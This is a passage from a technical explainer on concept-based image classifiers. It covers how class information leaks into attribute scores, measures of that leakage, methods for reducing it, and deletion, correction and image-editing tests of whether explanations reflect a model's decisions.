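it is now 1.0 for a cat, which gives the right answer a probability of 73% instead of 50%. The class penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Measured from the average score of 0.92, fur contributes 0.5 to the margin and so does the tail, because its score is below average and its weight is negative. The chart would give "fur" and "NOT tail" as reasons for "cat", even for a cat whose tail is in plain view.

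Havasi and colleagues identify two conditions that make leakage useful to a model. One is an incomplete list of attributes. They measure how complete a list is with

C = I(y; t) / I(y; t, x)

where t stands for the true attributes and x for the image. C is 1 if the image says nothing about the class beyond the attributes. In the example with three random numbers and one missing attribute, C is about 0.5.

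The other condition is a network that predicts each attribute separately. If an animal in a blurry photograph has either fur or scales, such a network may give each a probability of 0.5. If the two attributes were independent, there would be a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither, but these outcomes are impossible. A class layer that receives the two scores can learn that a pair of 0.5s means "one or the other", but a class layer that receives only yes-or-no answers can't.

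Havasi and colleagues handle correlated attributes by predicting them in sequence and using each answer to predict the next, so that a "yes" for fur makes "scales" unlikely. They handle incomplete attribute lists by adding a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no attributes that the model learns for itself. They report that yes-or-no models with these additions are competitive in accuracy with models that leak. Users can't read what the side channel contributes, but they can average over its possible values to get a prediction based only on the named attributes. If the decision changes, it depended on the unnamed ones.

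In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) tested further causes of leakage. Models with incomplete attribute lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, presumably because they can carry more extra information. Giving attribute errors more weight in training reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero, and too much weight could stop the model from learning the classes.

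They also found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when a linear class layer had to learn a nonlinear rule. Suppose a class has either spots or stripes but never both. A linear layer can't express that rule, so training may store the answer in one of the scores. This is a problem for anyone who chose a linear layer because it makes contributions exact. The evidence is a little uncertain, however, because one of the rules, as the paper prints it, is linear. It requires the third attribute and at least one of the other two, which a linear layer can learn exactly with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a cut-off of 2.5. Yet the paper reports only 69% accuracy, so either the formula or the accuracy figure is probably wrong.

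### Comparing soft scores with yes-or-no scores

One way to measure leakage needs class labels but no attribute labels:

1. Choose a cut-off for each attribute and convert every score to yes or no.
2. Train one class layer on the original "soft" scores and another on the yes-or-no scores.
3. Compare their accuracy on new images.

Mahinpei and colleagues use this difference to measure leakage. It corresponds to a difference in mutual information, I(soft scores; y) − I(yes-or-no scores; y), which is 1 bit in the stripes example. A flexible class layer gives a better estimate of this quantity than a linear one, but if the classifier itself uses a linear layer, the comparison with a linear layer is more informative about that classifier.

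A large difference doesn't prove leakage. A soft score can record real detail about an attribute as well as the model's uncertainty, for example about a half-hidden wing, and the class layer can legitimately use both. CLIP similarities also have no natural cut-off, and if the user picks a bad one, the yes-or-no scores will do poorly even without leakage.

A small difference doesn't rule out leakage either, because mistakes in yes-or-no scores can carry information about the class. If a model wrongly calls some plain animals striped, but only in class B, "striped" becomes evidence for B. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no attributes captured more about the images than one might expect.

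### Comparing scores with true attributes

If attribute labels are available, a user can apply the definition directly. Parisini and colleagues calculate an attribute-to-class leakage score for each attribute j:

max(0, [I(a_j; y) − I(t_j; y)] / H(y))

Here a_j is the attribute score and t_j its true label. Dividing by H(y) expresses the leaked information as a share of all the uncertainty about the class. The result is 1 for "striped" in the example, the highest possible value. A similar formula measures leakage between attributes j and k:

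max(0, I(a_j; a_k) / √(H(a_j) · H(a_k)) − I(t_j; t_k) / √(H(t_j) · H(t_k)))

This measure is positive if the two scores are more closely related than the attributes themselves, for example if the score for a red head also depends on wing colour. Parisini and colleagues average each measure over the attributes. They conclude that one model leaks more than another if both averages are higher, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. If one average is higher and the other is lower, they draw no conclusion.

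Experiments on artificial 3D shapes show why accuracy isn't enough to detect hidden class information. Two models trained on the shapes both got every attribute and class right. When the true attributes replaced the attribute scores, one model's class layer did as well as a layer trained on the true attributes, while the other's did 67 points worse. The leakage scores correctly distinguished the two models.

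Across eight data sets, the attribute-to-class measure's correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on CUB, compared with 0.44 for an older measure, and 0.49 on a set of skin-lesion photographs, compared with −0.06 for the older measure. These correlations may make the new measure look better than it is, because the models for each data set differed mainly in the type of score and the weight given to attribute errors. Both choices could affect leakage and the loss of accuracy at the same time.

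The formulas have several other weaknesses:

- Lost information can hide leaked information. If a true attribute provides 0.5 bits about the class, and its score keeps 0.3 of them but adds 0.2 from elsewhere, the measured leakage is zero.
- The attribute-to-class measure looks at one score at a time. In the example with cats and dogs, bright light might raise both scores by varying amounts, so that neither predicts the animal well alone but their difference still does.
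- The program has to estimate mutual information from a sample. Parisini and colleagues do this from the distances between neighbouring data points, a method that becomes biased if an attribute has a long vector instead of one number.
- For a continuous score between 0 and 1, the standard entropy formula never gives more than zero. Unless the program sorts the scores into bins, the between-attribute measure therefore needn't stay between 0 and 1.

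Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid the problems of lost information and separate scores. They measure I(y; a | t), the information that all the scores together add for someone who already knows all the true attributes. The user trains one classifier to predict the class from the true attributes and another to predict it from the true attributes and the scores, then calculates

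average of log₂ p(y | a, t) − log₂ p(y | t)

on new images. For the example with stripes, the true attribute gives the right class a probability of 0.5, and adding the score raises this to 1. The result is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit.

The estimate depends on the two classifiers. Makonnen and colleagues compared three types, mostly on artificial data with a known amount of leakage, and got the most reliable results from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be. The method also fails on the standard version of CUB, whichever classifiers are used, because the 112 species-level attributes already identify the species completely. The scores can't add any information, so the measured leakage is zero even for a model that ignores birds' wings and tails. Using this method on CUB would require attribute labels for individual photographs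 or a shorter list of attributes.

In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) instead define leakage as a decision that relevant information doesn't support, and propose a measure called irrelevant concept contribution. They report that models can match the best accuracy on common data sets while using only relevant attributes that contribute positively. The measure suits the digit experiment, where "is a 4" has no bearing on whether a 3 is odd. But someone has to decide which attributes are relevant to which class, and the measure could miss information hidden in a relevant attribute, for example if the score for "striped", which is relevant to zebras, also depends on the savannah behind them.

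### Removing attributes from the list

If a model relies on its attributes, removing useful ones and retraining it should lower its accuracy. Concept embedding models pass a vector for each attribute to the class layer. Parisini and colleagues, however, cite an experiment on CUB in which these models kept essentially the same accuracy after losing up to 90% of their attributes.

Stable accuracy is suspicious only if the missing attributes mattered. CUB's attributes overlap heavily, and Parisini and colleagues found that a class layer trained on the true values of just 22 of the 112 still identified 83.6% of the birds. The right reference is therefore the accuracy of a class layer trained on the true values of the remaining attributes. If a classifier that uses only those 22 attribute scores gets 90% right, some of its accuracy must come from information that the 22 labels don't contain. Accuracy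 below the reference doesn't show whether the scores leak class information, because a model can leak and also make mistakes that lower its accuracy.

This test and the comparison of soft and yes-or-no scores are the most practical for label-free models, because these models usually have no true attribute labels. Parisini and colleagues expect label-free models to leak about as much as jointly trained ones, because CLIP's vectors can carry class information into the scores. They recommend testing the models on data sets with attribute labels. A descriptor classifier has no trained class layer that could learn to exploit hidden differences, but its texts contain the class name, which is a more serious problem.

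### Yes-or-no scores and the minimal bottleneck

Making the scores uncorrelated isn't enough to remove leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tried a method that decorrelates them during training, and could still predict each of three attributes from the parts of the model assigned to the others. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, it has no correlation with its square, even though it determines the square completely.

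Yes-or-no scores remove small differences, such as the one between 0.93 and 0.91. The strictest version also trains the class layer on true attribute labels instead of the model's own scores, so the layer can't learn to use errors in those scores.

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but penalise any variation that the true attribute doesn't explain. Ordinary attribute training only asks for a high score when the attribute is present. Before its conversion to a probability, a score of 3 already means 95%, and a score of 8 is only slightly better, so the network can use the range in between to store something else. Their minimal bottleneck sets a target for each yes-or-no attribute, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. The training penalty for each attribute is

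γ · (score − target)² / 2

where γ sets the strength. The program also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score during training. A class layer can then make little use of a difference between 3.0 and 3.1.

To measure what remained, they withheld some attributes from the models. The first number in each cell is the average share of uncertainty about the withheld attributes that the scores removed, beyond what the supplied attributes would reveal. The second is class accuracy. MPI3D is another set of pictures with known properties, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

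| Leakage / class accuracy (%) | Shapes3D | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 18.1 / 100.0 | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 2.5 / 100.0 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Minimal bottleneck, medium penalty | 0.2 / 32.2 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
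| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 0.0 / 24.9 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |
| Yes-or-no scores, predicted in sequence | 18.4 / 29.7 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 | 1.6 / 89.9 |

On the artificial pictures, a strong penalty removes the leakage completely, and accuracy falls to about the level of the yes-or-no model. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss shouldn't count against their method, since the attributes never contained enough information to identify the shape. The strong penalty lowers accuracy by 4.1 points on CUB and 2.4 points on AwA2. Attribute accuracy hardly changes, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB and from 98.1% to 97.6% on AwA2.

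The leakage measure counts information about withheld attributes such as wall colour, so it can miss information about the class itself. With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, leakage is only 2.5%, but the model still names every shape correctly from colour and size. In the yes-or-no row, the leakage figure is as high as the ordinary model's, but Almudévar and colleagues measured it before the conversion to yes or no, and the class layer receives only the converted answers. A chart of that model's original numbers would show detail that played no part in the decision.

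The minimal bottleneck reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10, even with the strong penalty. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images. Attribute accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 85%, so many scores must have missed their targets on new images, and those misses may carry class information. On CUB, the reduction from 3.8% to 2.4% is not much larger than the reported uncertainty of about one point in each figure. A user who accepts lower accuracy in return for this kind of protection should still measure the leakage afterwards.

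### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real attribute lists are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can foresee and label everything a task will need. If the list omits "scales", a model that relies strictly on the listed attributes may be unable to recognise reptiles. A model must either get the missing information from the image some other way or be less accurate. He cites user studies in which people put accuracy before interpretability.

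He accepts that leakage can do harm, and proposes a "benign" form. Each attribute's representation has a part for the attribute itself and a remainder, r, and two conditions must hold approximately:

I(y; r | t) ≈ I(y; x | t)
I(y; attribute part j | r_j, the other representations) ≈ I(y; t_j | the other true attributes)

The condition in the upper line is that the remainders supply all the class information in the image that the true attributes lack. The condition in the lower line is that attribute j's information about the class stays in its own part. To encourage this, he adds a training term that penalises errors in the class when every attribute part holds its true value. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this term achieves the upper condition. For the lower condition, he offers only the hypothesis that networks prefer simple solutions and that keeping each attribute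 in its own part is simpler.

His main example is a model for CUB with 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed numbers. He compares it with a model that has the same 22 attributes, no unnamed numbers, and a class layer trained on true labels.

| | With 500 unnamed numbers | Named attributes only |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average AUC for the attributes | 0.937 | 0.939 |

He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two models without unnamed numbers, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01. He concludes that the leaking model uses the attributes much as the other model does, and that it is no less interpretable by the usual measures.

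This is good evidence that leakage needn't spoil the attribute scores or the ranking of their weights, but weaker evidence about the reasons for a decision. Five large weights can match between the two models while 500 small ones together contribute more, as happens in charts with a large undisplayed remainder, and the overlap doesn't measure that total. The leaking model was right on at least 25.7% of the photographs that the other model got wrong, and the unnamed numbers are the obvious place to look for the cause.

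Missing attributes may not explain most of the gain either. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% with the true values of what appear to be the same 22 attributes. The incomplete list therefore accounts for about 16 points of lost accuracy, and the model without leakage is another 36 points lower. Most of its shortfall probably comes from errors in the attribute scores, or from a class layer that was trained on true labels and then given imperfect scores. Better attribute prediction could recover some of this accuracy without leakage.

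Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a leaking model explains its predictions only partially, but argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain them either if the attribute list is incomplete. This seems to confuse explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's decision. An incomplete list can't fully explain why a bird is a bobolink, but if the class layer receives only accurate attribute scores, those scores fully explain why the model answered "bobolink". Someone judging an explanation needs to know why the model made its decision, even when the decision is wrong.

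For that purpose, the location of the extra information matters a great deal. In the model with 500 unnamed numbers, a program can add up their contributions and show the total on its own line. The chart then gives some of the reasons and indicates how much it leaves unexplained. If the information is inside the "striped" score, as in the example of classes A and B, the chart can't show it separately, and a reader will attribute the score's whole contribution to the stripes.

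Parisini and colleagues describe a medical case in which information hidden in the scores could be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample, using attributes such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the attributes. If the model encodes signs of spread in the score for the tumour's appearance, a doctor who examines the sample and corrects that score may erase the information about spread without knowing it was there. If the chart had a large bar for "information outside the listed attributes", the doctor would at least know to look for another reason.

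## Changing scores and images to see whether the decision follows

A doctor who corrects a score and watches the recommendation change is running an experiment on the model. Such experiments test whether a stated reason affected the decision, which accuracy figures and leakage measures don't test directly. The meaning of the result depends on what the experimenter changes.

| Intervention | What changes | What the result can show |
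|---|---|---|
| Delete some attribute scores, or keep only some | Numbers inside the classifier | Which scores the decision depends on |
| Replace a wrong score with the true value | Numbers inside the classifier | Whether the class layer uses a score as its name suggests |
| Edit the attribute in the picture | The image, and every score computed from it | Whether the decision depends on the attribute itself |

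### Keeping or deleting the top attributes

The attributes at the top of a chart are sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer using only them, and comprehensive if it gives a different answer without them. Researchers usually delete a score by setting it to zero.

With a linear class layer, both tests need only arithmetic. In the invented zebra example, horse has the second-highest score, 1.0 against zebra's 3.4. The table gives the zebra and horse scores after each test and omits elephant, which never has the highest score.

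| Attributes tested | Zebra / horse with only these | Zebra / horse without these |
|---|---|---|
| tusks | 0.9 / 0.9 (tie) | 2.5 / 0.1 |
| tusks and hooves | 1.7 / 1.7 (tie) | 1.7 / −0.7 |
| striped | 0.6 / −2.0 | 2.8 / 3.0 |

Stripes contribute the least of the three, but they are both sufficient and comprehensive on their own. Tusks and hooves together are neither, because they count equally for zebra and horse. A test like this can therefore show that a chart ranks its reasons badly. Visser and colleagues avoided this problem in their deletion tests on pairs of classes, where they ranked patterns by their effect on the margin.

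The tester also has to delete an attribute's score from every class. If the tester deletes hooves from the zebra score only, zebra's lead over horse falls from 2.4 to 1.6, as if hooves had helped to tell the two animals apart.

### Results for two classifiers built on CLIP

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, explain CLIP's choice among class names by building a copy of it that works through attributes. The copy multiplies CLIP's image vector by a matrix with one column per attribute, which gives the image's attribute scores. It does the same with the text vector of each class name. The class score is

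score(c) = Σ a_j · t_cj, summed over the attributes j

where a_j is the image's score for attribute j and t_cj is the class name's score for it, so t_cj plays the part of a weight. Training adjusts the matrix to reproduce CLIP's class probabilities while keeping each column close to CLIP's vector for the attribute's text.

In a test on 5,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, deleting the ten attributes with the largest contributions changed the classifier's answer for 845 photographs (16.9%). Deleting ten random attributes changed it for 70 (1.4%), and deleting only the attribute with the largest contribution changed it for 5.9%.

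The difference between 16.9% and 1.4% is large, but the random control is easy to beat. The model has 4,751 attributes, and on average only 490 of them contribute more than 0.01 for a given photograph. Ten random attributes would therefore include about one that matters noticeably. Deleting the attributes ranked 11th to 20th would be a harder comparison. The ten attributes that a chart would show did influence the class score, but about five answers in six stayed the same without them.

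The deletions also take place in the copy, so they aren't direct evidence about CLIP, although Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that CLIP uses these directions causally. The copy gives the same answer as CLIP for 92.9% of photographs in this test set. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the two agree on only 72.4%, so more than a quarter of the explanations would be for an answer that CLIP didn't give.

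*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* applies both tests to a classifier that needs far fewer attributes. This classifier also multiplies the image's attribute scores by the class name's, but it sets negative scores to zero and adds only the five largest products for each class. Without deletions, it classifies 81.7% of ImageNet images and 76.5% of CUB images correctly. The table gives its accuracy after each test. The random attributes are chosen only from those that contribute positively to the prediction.

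| Accuracy (%) | Keep top | Keep random | Delete top | Delete random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 attribute | 47.4 | 18.3 | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet, 3 attributes | 79.2 | 54.9 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet, 5 attributes | 81.7 | 76.4 | 3.9 | 22.1 |
| CUB, 1 attribute | 40.4 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 58.8 |
| CUB, 3 attributes | 72.6 | 57.2 | 7.6 | 27.2 |
| CUB, 5 attributes | 76.5 | 75.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 |

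The results for three attributes are the most useful. Keeping only the top three preserves nearly all of the accuracy, and removing them makes the model get most images wrong. A short chart would therefore show most of what this model's decision depends on. The random control is also fairly strict, because only about ten attributes contribute to a typical prediction, so five chosen at random from those would include two or three of the top five.

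However, full accuracy with five attributes is almost guaranteed, because the model adds up only five products per class. Apart from a rescaling that affects all classes equally, keeping the five that support the winning class leaves its sum unchanged and cannot raise the sum of any other class, so the winning class stays ahead.

### Why meaningless attributes would pass

In a linear class layer, setting the score of attribute j to zero changes the class score by

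−w_cj · a_j

which is exactly the contribution in the chart with its sign reversed. This is true whatever a_j measures. If someone swapped the labels "striped" and "tusks" in the zebra classifier, deleting the score now called "tusks" would still change the answer to "horse". Random directions with a trained class layer would pass in the same way, since some of them make larger contributions than others.

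Ozdemir and colleagues also report that the class score falls by an average of 0.031 when one attribute is deleted and 0.226 when ten are deleted. They take larger falls as a sign of stronger causal reliance. But their formula subtracts the deleted contributions from the class score, so the fall is the sum of those contributions and must grow as long as each newly deleted contribution is positive. The share of changed answers is better evidence because it also depends on the other classes, but neither measure depends on the attribute names.

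Some of the names in their explanations are clearly wrong. "A pack of dholes" (a kind of wild dog) is among the top attributes for cardinals, and "a hammock" is among the reasons for labelling a picture "sea". When they trained with much more weight on copying CLIP, accuracy rose slightly, but more unrelated attributes appeared at the top. Deleting those attributes would lower the class score just as reliably as deleting relevant ones.

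They defend the names by comparing each attribute's learned vector with CLIP's vector for its text, and find an average cosine of 0.65. The texts of two different attributes have a higher average cosine, 0.69, in the same model, so this result gives little reassurance that the names fit. They could still fit, because the texts share a large common component that training may have altered. Checking whether each learned vector is closer to its own name than to the other names would be more informative.

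Deletion tests are still worth running when a model's displayed numbers don't simply add up to the class score, or when a chart omits a large remainder, because the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether the top attributes are the ones that matter. But passing the test only supports the ranking of the reasons, and someone has to check their meaning separately.

### Replacing wrong scores with true ones

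Correcting a score relies on the attribute's name, so it can reveal things that a deletion can't. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray. She lowers the bone-spur score, and the class layer recomputes the arthritis grade. To simulate such corrections, the researchers replaced some of a model's wrong attribute scores with the true values. Accuracy rose substantially, beyond that of an ordinary network without attributes. The size of the gain depended on how they had trained the model, and models trained with too little weight on attribute errors responded poorly.

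This is evidence that the class layer uses at least some scores in the direction their names suggest. If a high "bone spur" score counted against arthritis, entering the true value would tend to make the answer worse. However, Koh and colleagues point out that a correction can help even if the attribute doesn't cause the condition. For example, swelling may be a good sign of arthritis that the model can use, even if it doesn't cause arthritis.

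Correcting more scores makes the test depend less on the image. Once someone has entered the true value of every attribute, the class layer no longer uses anything the network computed from the image. On CUB, where the species-level labels fully identify the bird, an independent model's class layer could then identify nearly every species even if the network's own scores had been random. The effect of one or a few corrections is therefore more informative than the accuracy after all of them.

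The class layers of the sequential and joint models receive scores without fixed limits, so it isn't obvious which number to use for "yes". A typical score from training images that show the attribute is a reasonable choice, but a much larger number could outweigh all the other attributes.

### Why a correction can make the answer worse

Corrections can do harm if the class layer relies on leaked information. In the previous section's example of classes A and B, small differences between the "striped" scores reveal the class, and a second score, "plain coat", is 1 for plain animals and 0 for striped ones. The class layer computes

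striped + 0.5 × plain coat

and answers "B" if the result is above 0.75, which gets every image right. Now suppose that a user enters the true value of "striped" for each image.

| Image | Result before | Result after | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, striped | 0.6 | 1.0 | B (wrong) |
| Class A, plain | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Class B, striped | 0.9 | 1.0 | B |
| Class B, plain | 0.9 | 0.5 | A (wrong) |

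Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% when the user merely confirms what the model had already detected, because doing so erases the small differences that identified the class.

Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures tend to predict this loss, which can differ greatly between otherwise similar models. In one experiment with artificial data, two models had nearly the same accuracy on attributes (99.3% and 99.5%) and on classes (99.0% and 99.1%). After full correction, one matched a class layer trained on true values and the other was 30 points below it. For another pair, trained on pictures of simple shapes, the shortfalls were 0 and 14 points.

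Parisini and colleagues regard poor results after correction as a certain sign of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, though entering values on the wrong scale could presumably have a similar effect. Good results don't rule leakage out. This is especially true of concept embedding models, which compute two vectors from the image for each attribute, one for "present" (v⁺) and one for "absent" (v⁻). The class layer receives the mixture

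a · v⁺ + (1 − a) · v⁻

where a is the attribute score. A correction sets a to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors but doesn't change its contents. If v⁺ contains information about the class, that information survives the correction. Training also exposes these models to random corrections, so they learn to respond well to them. Parisini and colleagues found that models of this type with more leakage may even improve more when someone corrects them.

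### Corrections that contain the answer

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports corrections on the full ImageNet and CUB test sets, using attribute labels from an object detector. The main method adds a fixed amount, half the 90th percentile of the model's positive scores, to the score of every attribute the detector found.

| Change to the attribute scores | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CUB accuracy (%) |
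|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Raise detected attributes by 0.5 δ | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| Raise detected attributes by δ | 84.7 | 77.2 |
| Raise detected attributes by 2 δ | 77.3 | 71.7 |
| Delete all attributes that the detector didn't find | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Replace all scores with yes-or-no labels | 49.4 | 58.6 |
| Raise wrongly matched attributes by 0.5 δ | 81.1 | 53.5 |

The smallest increase corrected 41% of the errors on ImageNet and made only 2.7% of the right answers wrong. On CUB, it corrected 61% of the errors and made 9.9% of the right answers wrong. In the control (last row), the researchers shuffled which label went with which score, and the gain disappeared. They conclude that the benefit depends on matching labels to the right scores.

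Another possible explanation is that raising the detected scores gives the model a strong hint about the right answer. As with VLG-CBM, the detector that made the training labels looked only for attributes on the list of the image's true class, and the hint arises if the test labels come from the same procedure. In another of the paper's experiments, deleting every score that wasn't on the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, without any information about which attributes were visible. The shuffled control removes the hint along with the names, so it can't separate the two explanations. A better control would raise attributes from the true class's list that the detector had looked for but not found.

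The poor results for complete replacement don't prove that the scores are meaningless either. Human checkers judged that 73% of the high-scoring attributes the detector had never searched for were present. Treating all of these as absent deletes a lot of correct evidence, and the yes-or-no labels also discard how strongly each attribute appeared.

The paper also reports changes to weights rather than scores. For one photograph, the model wrongly answered "barbershop", largely because of the attribute "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph showed no such sign. Setting that attribute's weight for "barbershop" to zero corrected the answer, which is good evidence that the false reason affected the decision. But this is a risky repair, because the sign would then no longer count towards "barbershop" in photographs that do show it. A similar change to the weight of "a customer"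 fixed five errors in a sample of 100 images and caused two new ones.

### Removing regions of the picture

A test on image regions comes closer to the picture itself. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, divide each image into regions before scoring it:

1. CLIP selects the attributes that best match the whole image.
2. A detector draws boxes around those attributes, and a segmentation model cuts out the region in each box.
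3. A network turns each region into a vector and then into attribute scores.
4. A linear layer turns each region's attribute scores into class scores.
5. An attention module gives each region a weight, and the weighted class scores add up to the final ones.

The explanation lists the regions that contributed most and the attributes that contributed most within each region. To delete a region, Eisenberg and colleagues set its vector to zero and recomputed the later steps, including the attention weights. To insert one, they set all vectors to zero and restored only that region's. The first column below gives the share of decisions that matched the original with only one region restored, and the second gives the share that changed after they deleted five regions. The test used 3,000 CUB images.

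| How the regions are ranked | Same answer with the top region only (%) | Different answer without the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.2 | 6.9 |
| By CLIP similarity | 84.9 | 17.6 |
| By size | 84.8 | 18.3 |
| By contribution to the class | 90.5 | 22.2 |
| By attention weight alone | 90.5 | 22.2 |

The top region is usually sufficient, but even the top five are seldom comprehensive. This is probably because the regions overlap, so several may contain most of the same bird. A random region is also sufficient for 68% of images, which fits this explanation.

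The last row is the important control. Attention weights don't use the attribute scores, but ranking regions by them gives the same results as ranking by the full contributions. The test therefore supports the choice of regions but provides no evidence about the attributes listed for them. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and add a separate check of the attribute names.

For that check, they matched 279 of the model's 369 attributes to CUB's annotations by comparing words, then used the labels for individual photographs. Mean average precision measures how close the correct attributes are to the top of a ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

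| Ranking of the attributes | Mean average precision (%) | Correct among the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Names attached to regions with high attention | 17.1 | 29.9 |
| Attribute scores only | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Full contributions | 18.4 | 26.3 |

The contributions do better than chance, but only about a quarter of the top five attributes match the annotations, and the simpler ranking by attention does better there. Noisy labels and imperfect word matching must account for some of the errors. Even so, a user who reads five attributes in such an explanation shouldn't assume that most are visible in the photograph.

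Training the scores to match their names didn't affect accuracy much either. On Waterbirds, a data set of birds on mismatched backgrounds, the model was 85.4% accurate with this part of the training and 85.3% without it. Training for accuracy alone would therefore do little to make the scores match their names.

### Editing the image

Setting a region's vector to zero doesn't change the picture. In tests that do change the picture, backgrounds are the easiest part to test because researchers can change them without altering the animal.

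Waterbirds combines birds from CUB with photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, the background usually matches the bird. Eisenberg and colleagues also generated a set of dog pictures. In its training images, 90% of the "companion" dogs stand in snow and 90% of the "working" dogs stand in jungle. The test images include every combination of animal and background. The table gives accuracy over all test images and for the combination with the lowest accuracy.

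| Overall / worst combination (%) | Waterbirds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.3 / 60.0 | 98.6 / 75.6 |
| Label-free model | 81.8 / 54.6 | 94.7 / 46.7 |
| Post-hoc model | 80.6 / 57.9 | 91.2 / 19.3 |
| Spatially grounded model | 85.7 / 72.0 | 97.7 / 87.4 |

Guessing between two classes would be right half the time, so the post-hoc model's 19.3% accuracy suggests that it relied mostly on the background in that group. Its explanation could still be correct, since "snow" could be one of the listed attributes. But if the chart named only features of the dog, this result would be strong evidence against the explanation.

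Eisenberg and colleagues also changed the pixels directly in 1,000 Waterbirds images. They kept only the regions used by the spatially grounded model and filled the rest with the average colour, then filled those regions and kept the rest.

| Accuracy (%) | Overall | Two easiest combinations | Two hardest combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original regions | 84.7 | 97.6 and 98.2 | 70.5 and 77.0 |
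| Regions kept, rest filled in | 84.1 | 88.7 and 89.3 | 78.1 and 84.1 |
| Regions filled in, rest kept | 61.3 | 90.6 and 97.3 | 30.3 and 34.5 |

The hardest combinations are presumably those in which the bird and background don't match. Hiding the background improves accuracy on these and lowers it on the others, so the background affects some of the model's decisions. Overall accuracy barely shows this effect because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

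Filling in an area of an image can understate or overstate that area's effect on the decision. The hole keeps the outline of the bird, which might identify it, and a flat patch of colour looks unlike anything in an ordinary photograph. Replacing the area with a realistic background avoids the flat patch but may leave visible edges, or a bird whose lighting doesn't fit the scene.

Changing only one attribute of the animal is harder. Painting over a zebra's stripes also changes the attribute "black and white coat", and the result may look so much like a horse that "horse" becomes a sensible answer. An image-generating program that adds a red crest to a yellow bird may also redden its face or reshape its beak, because it has learned which attributes go together, perhaps from the same kind of pictures as the classifier.

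A careful test therefore needs comparison images:

1. Run the original image and record all the attribute scores.
2. Put the image through the editing program without asking for a change, to see what the program alters by itself.
3. Change the attribute, and make a second version with an equally large change somewhere irrelevant.
4. Run the whole classifier on each version and compare all the attribute scores, including those that should have stayed the same.
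5. Repeat the test on several images, adding the attribute to some and removing it from others.

With a linear class layer, the user can divide the change in the margin between the edited attribute j and all the others:

change in margin = (w_pj − w_qj) · Δa_j + Σ (w_pi − w_qi) · Δa_i, summed over the other attributes i

Here p is the chosen class, q is the foil, and Δ is the change in a score between the original and the edited image. If most of the change comes from the sum, either the edit altered something else or other scores respond to the edited attribute. Looking at the edited image can help to tell which.

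### Adding the missing attribute to test a rejection

The same method can test a reason such as "NOT tusks". If missing tusks are part of why the classifier rejected "elephant", adding tusks to the zebra should reduce zebra's lead over elephant. In the section on rejections, that lead was 5.0, and each additional point of tusk score reduced it by 1.8. The table shows three possible results of painting realistic tusks onto the zebra, all invented.

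| | Tusk score, before and after | Change in lead through tusks | Change through other attributes | New lead of zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | −1.5 to 2.5 | −7.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Result B | −1.5 to −1.0 | −0.9 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Result C | −1.5 to −1.0 | −0.9 | −4.5 | −0.4 |

Result A supports the stated reason, because the score responds to the tusks and the answer changes to "elephant". In Result B, the score hardly responds to them. It may be measuring an elephant's whole head, in which case "NOT tusks" means that the picture contains no elephant's head. In Result C, the answer changes, but mostly through other attributes such as "a trunk" or "grey skin", so a user who looked only at the final answer would count it as a success.

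Looking at the two class scores separately also helps, because zebra's lead over elephant would shrink whether the zebra score fell or the elephant score rose. Strange tusks might make the picture less like a zebra without making it more like an elephant. If the stated reason is right, the elephant score should rise.

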